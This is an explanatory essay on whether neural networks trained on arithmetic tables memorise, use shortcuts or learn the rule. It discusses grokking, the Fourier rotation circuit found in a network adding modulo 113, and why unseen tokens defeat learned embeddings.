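# Do neural networks learn the rule or memorise when they get unseen numbers right?

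## What is the dispute about?

Neural networks trained on part of an arithmetic table can often fill in the rest, and researchers disagree about what such a network has learned. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one much-studied case, a small network trained to add modulo 113. Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7, because 9 is 2 more than 7. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of these, roughly 3,800, and tested it on the other 8,900 or so. After long enough training it got nearly all of the test sums right, whereas guessing would get fewer than one in a hundred.

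The network may have learned the rule of addition modulo 113. Some people go further and say that it has learned what the symbols stand for. Others suspect that it has memorised the sums it was trained on and gets the rest right by some trick that works for this table.

### How the experiment works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Input numbers pass through layers of simple units, which multiply them by the weights and add up the results to produce the output. A small network has thousands of weights and a large language model has billions. The weights start out random, so an untrained network produces nonsense. Training usually works by *gradient descent*. The training program measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples (the *loss*), works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, nudges every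 weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Nobody writes a procedure for addition into the weights. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the network quickly got its training sums right, but it took around 10,000 passes through them before it also got unseen sums right. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

The network's inputs are *tokens*. In a language model a token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, but here each whole number is one token. The network receives a number as a row of 113 slots, with a 1 in that number's slot and 0 in the rest, so 6 is no closer to 7 than to 90. The first set of weights turns each row into an *embedding*, a list of 128 numbers, which training adjusts along with everything else. If the embeddings end up in a regular arrangement, such as a circle, training has produced it. Nanda and colleagues were following up experiments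 in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which compared the task to a Sudoku because the network has a partly filled grid of symbols and can learn about each symbol only from how it combines with the others.

Both groups used a *transformer*, the design behind most large language models, though language models are far larger. Its attention mechanism lets the calculation at one position draw on other positions, so the answer read off at the equals sign can depend on both numbers before it. Language models are trained by *next-token prediction*. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and training then adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). The training text includes arithmetic because people write sums down.

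The sums that the researchers kept out of training are *held-out data*, which the network cannot get right by recall alone. *Weight decay*, also important in these experiments, steadily pulls every weight towards zero during training, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect on a toy task with strings of thirty 1s and 0s, where the answer depends only on the first three digits. The network at first used all thirty, since the irrelevant digits help to tell one training string from another. Weight decay then shrank the weights attached to the other twenty-seven towards zero, and the network began to answer correctly on new strings.

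### Memorisation, shortcut or rule

Pearce and colleagues, like much of the literature, ask whether networks memorise or generalise. *Semantic Deception* (2025) asks whether large language models add by generalisation or by something like a lookup table, and reports that earlier studies support both. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also describes two camps, but they disagree over whether models learn a proper algorithm or a set of pattern-matching heuristics. Such heuristics are neither a lookup table nor the algorithm, so the dispute needs more than two categories.

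Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, supply a better scheme, which sorts the procedures a network might learn by the tests they pass. Some work on the training data and fail on fresh examples of the same kind. Others pass on fresh examples of the same kind and fail once the examples differ in some systematic way. The intended procedure passes there too. Carried over to arithmetic, this gives three hypotheses about a network that answers correctly:

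- *Memorisation*: the network has stored each training question with its answer, and has nothing to say about other questions.
- *Shortcut*: it follows a procedure simpler than the intended rule, or different from it, that gives right answers on some range of inputs and wrong ones elsewhere.
- *Rule*: it computes the function that generated the data, throughout the range in question, by a procedure that is not a table.

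Suppose a network learns to add two-digit numbers, 10 to 99, by training on a random half of the 8,100 possible sums. If it memorises, it stores a list of those 4,050 sums. If it uses a shortcut, it might add each column and never carry, a possibility that Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) raised about their own network in *Learning to Execute*. If it learns the rule, it uses the method that children learn at school. Two sums from the held-out half can be used to compare these three approaches.

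| Hypothesis | 42 + 36 (no carry) | 47 + 38 (carry) | Share of held-out sums right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | a guess | a guess | close to zero |
| Shortcut: add columns, never carry | 78 | 75 | 55% |
| Rule: add columns and carry | 78 | 85 | 100% |

The 55% is exact over the whole table, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to 9 or less. Accuracy on held-out sums with a carry, measured separately, therefore distinguishes the hypotheses. A real network is unlikely to learn never to carry, since that gets 45% of its training sums wrong. More plausibly, it would add without carrying and memorise the training sums for which this fails. It would then score 100% in training but only 55% on the held-out half. People who speak of memorisation stretched by shortcuts mean something like this.

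Networks can memorise their training data without learning the rule. Power and colleagues trained networks on one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and the networks fitted the training data but never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the operation's table.

Shortcuts are harder to detect. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures laid out the same way. When the shapes appeared in other corners, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned their locations and ignored their shape. As long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures, a test score can't show which of the two a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues also repeat a story about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze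 but were smelling the paint. They concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Arithmetic is a good test case partly because nobody disputes the right answer to a sum such as 47 + 38.

For the network that adds modulo 113, the score on held-out sums rules out pure memorisation. It also nearly rules out a shortcut, because Nanda and colleagues tested every sum they had not used in training, and a shortcut would get some of them wrong. Few tests can be this complete. There are about 10¹⁸ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so any test of ordinary addition at that length covers only a tiny fraction of them.

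### Two senses of "semantics"

If the network has learned the rule, whether it has thereby learned what the symbols mean depends on the sense of "meaning". In the structural sense, a symbol's meaning is its place in a system of relations. In addition modulo 7, for example, 5 is the symbol that gives 2 when added to 4, 0 when added to 2, and so on through the table. In the referential sense, a symbol's meaning is what it refers to, such as the number five itself or the size of a particular heap of apples.

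Philosophers have made this distinction under several names. Coelho Mollo and Millière identify five kinds of "grounding", including relational and referential grounding, and argue that referential grounding is the one at issue for language models. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly describes referential grounding as connecting a model's states to things outside the model, and relational grounding as concerning the structure of relations among representations. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something external to language, so by their definition relations among symbols, however rich, do not constitute meaning.

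A remark by Power and colleagues explains why most of the experiments bear only on the structural sense. Addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication modulo a prime p, with zero left out, have the same table under different labels. For p = 7, replacing the labels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 (the successive powers of 3 modulo 7) turns every correct sum modulo 6 into a correct product modulo 7. For instance, 4 + 5 = 3 becomes 4 × 5 = 6. If a network receives only arbitrary labels, nothing in its input distinguishes addition from multiplication. It can fill in the table perfectly either way, so a perfect score cannot show that its token for "4" refers to the number four.

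Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a lay account of this research, describes such a network as having learned "the general structure of the numbers". This is a claim in the structural sense, so supporting it takes more than right answers. It also requires evidence that the network's internal organisation mirrors the relations among the numbers.

### An old worry

Doubt about memorisation is older than both grokking and the transformer. Zaremba and Sutskever trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads its input one character at a time, to produce the output of short computer programs. They also trained it on sums such as 398345 + 425098. It reached 99% accuracy on sums of two nine-digit numbers that were not in the training set.

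In the test that produced the 99% figure, the program supplied the correct earlier digits whenever the network predicted the next one, so one mistake could not lead to another. Zaremba and Sutskever say that accuracy would almost surely be lower without this help. They also seem to have scored each character separately, since they put random guessing at about 8.3%, or one in twelve possible characters. If mistakes were independent, 99% accuracy per character would still leave about 10% of ten-digit answers with an error.

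Zaremba and Sutskever then criticised their own result in a section headed "Critique". They argued that perfect addition requires the right order of digits and the right carries, but that there are many ways to add imperfectly. One is to ignore carries. Another is to memorise every sum of two-digit numbers, split long numbers into two-digit blocks, and add block by block. For 1275 + 1350, this method adds 12 to 13 and 75 to 50 but fails to carry the hundred between blocks, so it gives 2525 instead of 2625. They wrote that they did not know how heavily their model relied on memorisation, or how far its algorithm was from the correct one.

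Taken literally, neither of their two examples would reach 99%, because in random sums a carry arrives about half the time, but it is easy to construct a shortcut that would. The shortcut decides whether to carry into a column by looking only at the two columns to its right. It fails only when both of those columns add up to exactly 9 and a carry is coming from further right. This affects about one digit in 200, so the shortcut gets 99.5% of digits right on random sums, even though it is not addition. For 444,444,445 + 555,555,555, it returns 999,999,000 instead of 1,000,000,000, but a random sample of nine-digit sums will almost never contain a case like that. The LSTM's score therefore could not rule out a shortcut of this kind, though this is not evidence that the LSTM used one.

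Zaremba and Sutskever also wrote that creating "a big discrepancy between the training and test data" would show whether a network had learned the rule or memorised. They drew their own training and test sums from the same distribution and left this experiment for later. Six years later, Geirhos and colleagues recommended the same test for shortcuts in general.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 large language models had learned a rule for addition. They defined a rule as an algorithm that applies consistently across all valid inputs, and reasoned that a system with such a rule should add just as well when ten arbitrary symbols replace the ten digits. The models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on ordinary numerals but 7.5% or less on the substitute symbols, and Yan and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns.

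That conclusion seems hasty. Zaremba and Sutskever pointed out that scrambling the characters before training makes no difference to a network like theirs, because it starts with no information about what the characters mean. Yan and colleagues swapped the symbols after training, so their test also requires the models to use an unfamiliar code fluently. Many people who can add would struggle with that. The models tested are also several generations old.

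The sceptical case is still current, though. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a model which places Paris in France and France in Europe will place Paris in Europe because training has stored the geometry of their vectors, not because the model represents the general rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. According to the paper, the model fails on the same question about Kyoto, Japan and Asia if it has no vector for Kyoto. The network that adds modulo 113 has the same limitation. It has an embedding for each number from 0 to 112 but none for 113, so it cannot take 113 + 2 as input, although anyone who knows the rule can answer it at once.

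## What counts as an unseen number?

In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, as in Power and colleagues' before it, the researchers held out pairs of numbers, not individual numbers. Grokking is therefore wrongly described, as it often is, as success on numbers that the network has never seen. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, each number from 0 to 112 occurs in 225 of the 12,769 sums (113 with it first and 113 with it second, minus one because its sum with itself is in both groups). Training on a random 30% of the sums therefore gave the network about 68 sums containing any given number. The chance that a random split would leave any number out of training entirely is less than one in 10³⁰.

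Researchers use "unseen" for at least five different tests. In one, a network must complete 47 + 38 after training on dozens of other sums with 47. In another, it must name the number after 47 when 47 itself was missing from training. Success in any of these tests rules out pure memorisation, but they differ in which shortcuts they rule out and in what a failure means.

| What is new | Example | Shortcuts that success excludes | What failure excludes |
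|---|---|---|---|
| A pair of familiar numbers | 47 + 38, with other sums containing 47 and 38 in training | Those that go wrong in the tested part of the table | The rule |
| A number made of familiar digits | The number after 47, with 46, 48 and 37 in training | Those that depend on recognising particular whole numbers | The rule for numbers of that length |
| A larger or longer number | 1,000, with −5 to 5 in training | Those that work only in the trained range | The rule beyond the trained range |
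| A symbol | Whether § § is a matching pair, with only letters in training | Those that depend on recognising particular symbols | Often nothing, because the network has no usable embedding for § |
| A rule | Completing examples of 2x + 3y modulo 7, with other multipliers in training | Those that work only for the trained rules | A general method for that family of rules |

### Why a missing token defeats the network

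Suppose that each whole number is one token and that 47 never appears in training. The value in a token's input slot multiplies that token's row of embedding weights. The slot for 47 holds a 0 in every training example, so the weights in row 47 have no effect on the loss, and gradient descent does not update them. After training, the row still holds its initial random values, or values near zero if weight decay has shrunk them. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, call such an embedding "untrained noise".

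More training on other numbers doesn't help, because row 47 is not connected to rows 46 and 48. The later layers have learned to use the trained rows, and their output for an untrained row is arbitrary. So a failure here is not evidence that the network failed to learn the rule. A person who can add also couldn't answer § + 2 without being told what § stands for. People can answer 113 + 2 because they read 113 as three familiar digits, not as a new symbol.

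Gupta and Varma (2023), in *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, show how much this matters. To study how children come to understand that every number has a next one, they trained two kinds of small network on the successor function, which maps each whole number to the next. The data were the 99 pairs from 0 → 1 to 98 → 99. In each of 25 runs, they trained on a random 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest.

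One network had a separate input slot for each number (*one-hot* input). In all 25 runs, it got 100% of its training pairs right and 0% of the test pairs. Guessing would have done better, getting about five of some 500 test questions right. The network did worse than guessing because of how training affects its output, not because it lacked an embedding for the unseen numbers. Only 47 has 48 as its successor, so if the network never trains on 47, 48 is never a right answer, and every training example pushes the probability of 48 down.

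The other network received numbers in place-value form, with ten slots for the tens digit and ten for the ones digit. When 47 is held out, 46 and 48 still train the slot for four tens, and 37 and 57 train the slot for seven ones. This network scored 93% in training and 24% on the test. That is far above chance, so it hadn't merely memorised, but it is a poor result, because adding one to the last digit and never carrying would get about 91% of the pairs right. The two networks also differed in depth and training time, though notation alone is enough to explain the first network's 0%.

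A held-out number such as 47 was a new symbol for the one-hot network but a new arrangement of familiar digits for the place-value network. The notation, as well as the number, therefore determines what a researcher is testing.

Gupta and Varma also looked for learned structure by comparing the hidden-layer values for each number and its successor. They used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of values point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.74 in the place-value network for neighbours within the same ten and 0.65 across a boundary such as 29 to 30. The boundaries made no difference in the one-hot network. Gupta and Varma had predicted the drop, but some of it results from the notation itself, because 28 and 29 share an input slot while 29 and 30 share none.

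A network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do badly on unseen numbers made of familiar parts. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained networks to turn number words into numbers, such as "five hundred and fifteen" into 515. They used 169 numbers for training, including 0 to 19 and at least one use of every word, and tested the networks on 631 others. A standard LSTM had an average error of 0.003 in training and 29.4 on the test. Adding a module with weights designed for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division reduced the test error to 0.41. Both networks had seen the same words, but the module's designers had built in much of the rule, since reading "five hundred and fifteen" means multiplying 5 by 100 and adding 15.

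### Outside the trained range

A network can also receive a number as the value of a single input. Then no embedding is missing, because 1,000 enters through the same input as 3. Trask and colleagues tried this with one of the simplest rules, the identity function, which returns the number it is given. Their networks had three hidden layers of eight units and trained on numbers from −5 to 5. They trained 100 networks for each choice of *activation function*, which each unit applies to its total before passing on the result. They measured the average error over all whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. A network that always answered 0 would have an average error of about 500.

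| Activation function | What it does to a unit's total | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Hardtanh | Cuts it off at −1 and 1 | 495.47 |
| Tanh | Bends it smoothly towards −1 and 1 | 493.65 |
| ReLU | Replaces negative totals with 0 | 83.63 |
| PReLU | Scales negative totals by a learned factor | 14.66 |
| None | Leaves it alone | below 0.0001 |

The errors near 495 are what we would expect from a network that copied its input between −5 and 5, and answered 5 for everything larger and −5 for everything smaller. Its average error would be 495.3. Networks built from units that level off also level off, and these seem to have done so roughly where their training data stopped. With ReLU, the output continues beyond the trained range as a straight line, but the slope is usually a little wrong, so the error grows with distance. A network without any activation function extrapolates perfectly because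 it can only compute a straight line, so getting −5 to 5 right determines its answers everywhere.

Trask and colleagues say that failures outside the trained range look more like memorisation than abstraction, but in the terms used here they look like a shortcut. On a related task, networks had to pick out two groups of inputs from a list and add them all up. Networks with ReLU6 units (ReLU with a ceiling at 6) had an error of 0.2 on held-out inputs within the trained range and 42.6 outside it, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is an untrained network. A lookup table could not have achieved the 0.2, because it would have had no entries for the held-out inputs.

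The paper also overstates the failure. It reports that no standard architecture extrapolated, but in its fuller results, networks with plain ReLU units had an error of 0.0 outside the training range on this addition task. They did worse on subtraction (14.5) and division (17.5). Whether a network extrapolates correctly can therefore depend on a detail as small as a ceiling on its units' output, and failure outside the training range doesn't show that the network lacked the rule inside it.

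### Symbols that never appeared

Nobody can test addition with a wholly new symbol, because § + 2 has no answer until someone says what § means. But some rules treat all symbols alike, such as those for checking whether two symbols match or counting how often one occurs in a list. A new symbol is a fair and demanding test of these rules.

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies *template tasks*. In the simplest, the network should answer +1 to any string of the form αα and −1 to any of the form αβ, where α and β stand for any two different symbols. It might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, and then be tested on CC and CD.

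They prove that a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, fails this test however much training data it gets. The proof makes the argument about missing embeddings precise. The weights for C in first place, C in second place and D in second place all start out random, and training never fits them to any data. Nothing links the two Cs, so the network has no basis for treating CC differently from CD. Averaged over random starting weights, it gives both strings the same answer, but the correct answer is +1 for one and −1 for the other. Its expected squared error on at least one of the strings is therefore 1 or more, no better than always answering 0.

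Transformers have a way out. Their attention mechanism multiplies the embeddings at different positions with one another, and an embedding multiplied with itself gives a large number even if the embedding is random. The network can therefore register that two symbols match without having learned anything about either. For a simplified transformer, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the error on strings of new symbols is, with high probability, at most

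C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the allowed chance of exceeding the limit (apart from a term that vanishes quickly as n grows), and C depends on the task. The diversity of the data, ρ, is 1 divided by the probability that the commonest substituted symbol turns up in an example. If one symbol per example were drawn evenly from 100, ρ would be 100, and quadrupling the alphabet would halve the second term. More examples with the same few symbols would leave that term where it was.

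The theorem covers a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the last layer learns. Ordinary two-layer transformers behaved similarly in experiments. They trained on two short programs, each of which sets one variable to 1 and another to −1 and then prints one of them. They were tested on giving the printed value when the variables had new names. They did better on new names as the numbers of training examples and names increased together, but they needed a very large number of examples to do well on such a simple task. Adding one adjustable number to each attention head, which made matches easier to detect, cut the data needed by about a factor of ten.

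Recognising a new symbol is easier than producing one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also tested transformers on copying their input, so that the right answer to D was D, and found that large ones failed on symbols absent from training. Their proof covers only the start of training, but in their experiments the failure worsened with longer embeddings. Gupta and Varma's one-hot network had both problems, since it had to read an unfamiliar 47 and write an unfamiliar 48.

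A counting task directly tests whether the embeddings cause the failure. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers to count how often a given symbol occurs in a sequence of 50, using 32 symbols, and then tested them with 64 symbols. Transformers with ordinary learned embeddings failed, but two other versions could count the new symbols. One received each symbol as a quantity, and the other gave each symbol a random embedding that training could not change.

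An untrained embedding is random too, so the difference between the two versions probably lies in the rest of the network. With learned embeddings, training moves the embeddings of the 32 familiar symbols away from their random starting points, and the later layers adapt to where they end up. With fixed embeddings, the later layers have to learn to count random vectors, and a new symbol is just another random vector. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that giving each symbol its own learned embedding is the fundamental obstacle to handling new symbols. That seems right for this task, but their standard transformer also broke down on familiar symbols once the sequences were longer than 50.

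### When new symbols become indistinguishable

Several new symbols at once raise a further difficulty, which Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, identified. Many transformers use the same vector for a token twice, as its embedding on the way in and as its output weights on the way out. In these networks the vector of an absent token does change during training, because the network still has to learn not to produce it. Every absent token gets nearly the same push, away from whatever the network is computing when some other token is the right answer. Lazić and colleagues prove that, under gradient descent with weight decay, one training step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

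1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the step size, λ the weight decay strength, r a limit on the length of the vectors that reach the last layer, and p the highest probability that the network gives to either absent token on any training example. Once the network fits its training data, p is close to zero, so the factor drops below 1 and the two vectors move closer together with each step. In experiments with AdamW, a more common training method, the vectors of absent tokens also became similar, even without weight decay. The proof doesn't cover that case, but the shared push may explain it.

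In practice, the network can hardly tell one new symbol from another. Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", holding 100 tokens out of training and varying the number of symbols in training from 150 to 9,600. The standard design failed even when only one symbol was new. With an added mechanism for copying tokens from the question, the network handled one new symbol if it had trained on enough symbols, but it failed when every symbol was new, however many it had trained on. Freezing all the embeddings at their random starting values let every version generalise to new symbols, which agrees well with what Yehudai and colleagues found for counting.

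The effect also appears in Gemma 3, a family of language models whose vocabulary includes 99 tokens deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of unused tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, it was 0.24 compared with 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model further on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols and fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives. They suspect that the similar embeddings slowed learning, though the model also had no earlier training on the unused tokens as words or variable names.

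In work on modular arithmetic that Lazić and colleagues cite, He and colleagues (2024) found that models began to handle new rules once their training set contained enough different ones. Storing a separate table for each training rule can't explain this success, but the success extends only to the family of rules that the researchers drew from.

### How much depends on notation

If each whole number has its own learned embedding, the network will fail on a number missing from training, or get it right by luck, whatever it has learned about the others. Representing numbers as digits, number words or quantities makes success possible, but the results above range from 24% to nearly perfect, so accuracy also depends on architecture and training data.

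A network's success on unseen numbers can be partly due to how the numbers are encoded. Place-value input already sorts numbers into tens and ones, and input given as a quantity already includes their order and spacing. A network that receives 47 as an arbitrary label has to discover all of this from how 47 combines with other labels, which makes success harder and more impressive. The networks that grok modular addition receive numbers as labels of this kind. They can't take a new number as input, so the evidence about what they have learned has to come from held-out pairs and from their weights.

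## What happens inside a network that groks modular addition?

Power and colleagues first observed grokking in tests on held-out pairs. They wrote out complete tables for about a dozen operations, most of them modulo 97, and trained a small transformer on a random share of each table, representing each number with its own symbol.

Their most dramatic example is division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 more than 97. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, because y cannot be zero, and the network trained on half of them. It got nearly all of its training entries right in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. On the held-out half, it did little better than guessing for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly everything right. At 50,000 steps, it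 would have seemed only to have memorised its half of the table.

The wait depends heavily on the share of the table used in training. Power and colleagues measured this on a table for combining reorderings of five objects, which has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. When the training share was around 25–30%, each percentage point they removed lengthened the median wait for 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%, so removing five points would multiply the wait by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training entries hardly changed. On the same table, weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes to training. Grokking can still happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in the division run because they wanted to show how late generalisation can begin.

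Operations that give the same answer when x and y are swapped, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar ones that don't, such as x − y. The networks failed on x³ + xy² + y even with 95% of the table, but Power and colleagues stopped those runs after 100,000 steps, a tenth of the length of the division run, so the networks might have generalised with more training.

A single network can also learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it. In another experiment, the researchers made some of the training entries wrong by shuffling their answers. With up to 1,000 wrong entries, the networks still learned every training entry, including the wrong ones, and needed little more data than before to generalise to the rest of the table.

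Finally, Power and colleagues looked at the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition. These weights form a long list of numbers for each possible answer, and the researchers used a standard method to plot each list as a point in two dimensions. The points fell roughly on a circle, with each answer between the numbers 8 more and 8 less than it. The plot suggested that the network had learned some of the structure of modular addition, but it didn't show whether the network used the circle to add.

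### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues answered that question for their network, which adds modulo 113 and is even simpler than Power's. It has one layer of attention, followed by a layer of 512 ReLU units that researchers call the *MLP*. By studying the weights and the values inside the network, they worked out an algorithm that they named *Fourier multiplication*. It has three steps:

1. The embedding turns each number a into a point on a circle, at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the *frequency*. The network stores the point as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa).
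2. Attention and the MLP combine the points for a and b into a point at the angle w(a + b). Adding the coordinates would not do this, so the network has to multiply them, as in the identities taught in trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

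The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores. It doesn't need a separate operation to wrap round at 113, because 113 steps round the circle lead back to the starting point.

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. At frequency 1, each number is a seventh of a turn from the next, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). The identities then give

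cos: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22
sin: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

This is the point at 102.9°, or two sevenths of a turn, which is where the number 2 is. The two angles add up to 462.9°, but a full turn drops out. At frequencies 2 and 3, each number is two or three sevenths of a turn from the next, and the same calculation applies. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
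|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer gets exactly −0.5. For a wrong answer, frequencies 0 to 6 give seven points spaced evenly round the circle, so their cosines add up to 0. Frequency 0 always contributes 1, and frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat the cosines of 3, 2 and 1. So 1 plus twice the total for frequencies 1, 2 and 3 must be 0, which makes that total −0.5.

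Modulo 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies, and Nanda's network used only five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In principle, one would be enough, because the right answer always scores highest, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other on the circle, since 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at that frequency, against 1 for the right answer. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total over the two frequencies is about 0.01, against 2 for the right answer. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

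Which frequencies a network uses seems to depend on its random starting weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this in networks with a single layer of 512 hidden units and no attention, trained to add modulo 23. Each unit began with a random mixture of frequencies and ended with one. They proved, for a simplified version of the network, that the remaining frequency is the one that is strongest and best matched between the unit's input and output weights at the start. With so many units, each of the 11 available frequencies remained in at least one, so these networks used the full set, as in the example with 7.

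### Four lines of evidence

Any list of 113 numbers, even a random one, is a sum of waves at different frequencies, just as any sound is a sum of pure tones. Finding waves in a network therefore isn't evidence of anything by itself. A random list would need all 56 frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that the network uses only a few and that it uses them to add.

The network's embedding started out random. By the end of training, only six of the 56 frequencies had any real strength in it, and five of those mattered in the rest of the network. The attention patterns and the MLP units also rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed.

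Next, Nanda and colleagues checked whether the parts fit together as the algorithm requires. The weights that turn the MLP's output into scores form a grid of 113 × 512 numbers. A formula containing only sine and cosine waves at the five key frequencies reproduces this grid with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. They then took the ten quantities that these weights extract from the MLP's output, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and compared them with cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These formulas explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. A sum of five cosine waves explained 95% of the variance in the final scores, which are about 1.4 million numbers covering all pairs and all candidate answers.

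The third line of evidence comes from individual units. For 433 of the 512 units in the MLP, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, with products of at most two of them, explained more than 85% of the unit's variance. Each unit's outgoing weights carried the same frequency as the unit, so the network largely splits into separate groups of units, one per frequency.

Lastly, Nanda and colleagues changed the trained network and measured the effect on its loss, which depends on the probability the network gives to the right answer. The loss is 0 if the network gives the right answer a probability of 1, and 4.73 if it gives all 113 answers the same probability.

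| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the final scores with a sum of five cosine waves | 0.00000005 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten quantities that the output weights read off | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten quantities and keep the rest | 5.27 |

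Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. The last row of the table shows that the network does worse than guessing without ten of a possible 512 quantities. The improvements are tiny in absolute terms, but they suggest that the 5% of variance that the cosine waves fail to explain is mostly noise. If it contained part of the method, removing it should have made the network worse.

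These tests are needed because finding structure in a network's weights doesn't prove that the network uses it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of Gromov (2023) in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Gromov proposed a formula for similar networks and showed that each unit's weights had roughly a single frequency. Yip and colleagues argue that this falls well short of showing that the network follows the formula.

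The result holds in other networks too. Nanda and colleagues trained four others in the same way from different random starting weights, and each used its own three or four key frequencies. They then varied the training share, the number of layers and the modulus. In 20 of these 21 further networks, a sum of cosine waves explained between 84% and 99% of the variance in the scores. In the remaining network, which had only two key frequencies, it explained 64%. The fit was also looser, at 71–74%, in networks trained with light *dropout* (switching off random units during training) instead of weight decay, and their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

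### Three phases of training

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training, when the network still got most held-out sums wrong. For this they defined two *progress measures*, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy appears stuck.

*Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores. It falls as the rotation algorithm takes shape, even if other parts of the network are still spoiling the answers. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing them should disrupt answers that come from rotation but not memorised answers, which are spread over all the frequencies. So a rise in excluded loss means the network has come to depend on rotation even for sums it had already memorised.

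The two measures divide the training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the training data | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

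A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. During the second phase, the network builds a circuit that adds by rotation, with no visible effect on its training or held-out loss, because it already gets the training sums right and the memorised material still interferes with its answers to held-out sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which shows that the rotation algorithm is a special case of a method for a wider class of tables, describes this interference as noise that heavily hampers the general algorithm. In the third phase, weight decay removes the memorised material, and accuracy on held-out sums rises sharply.

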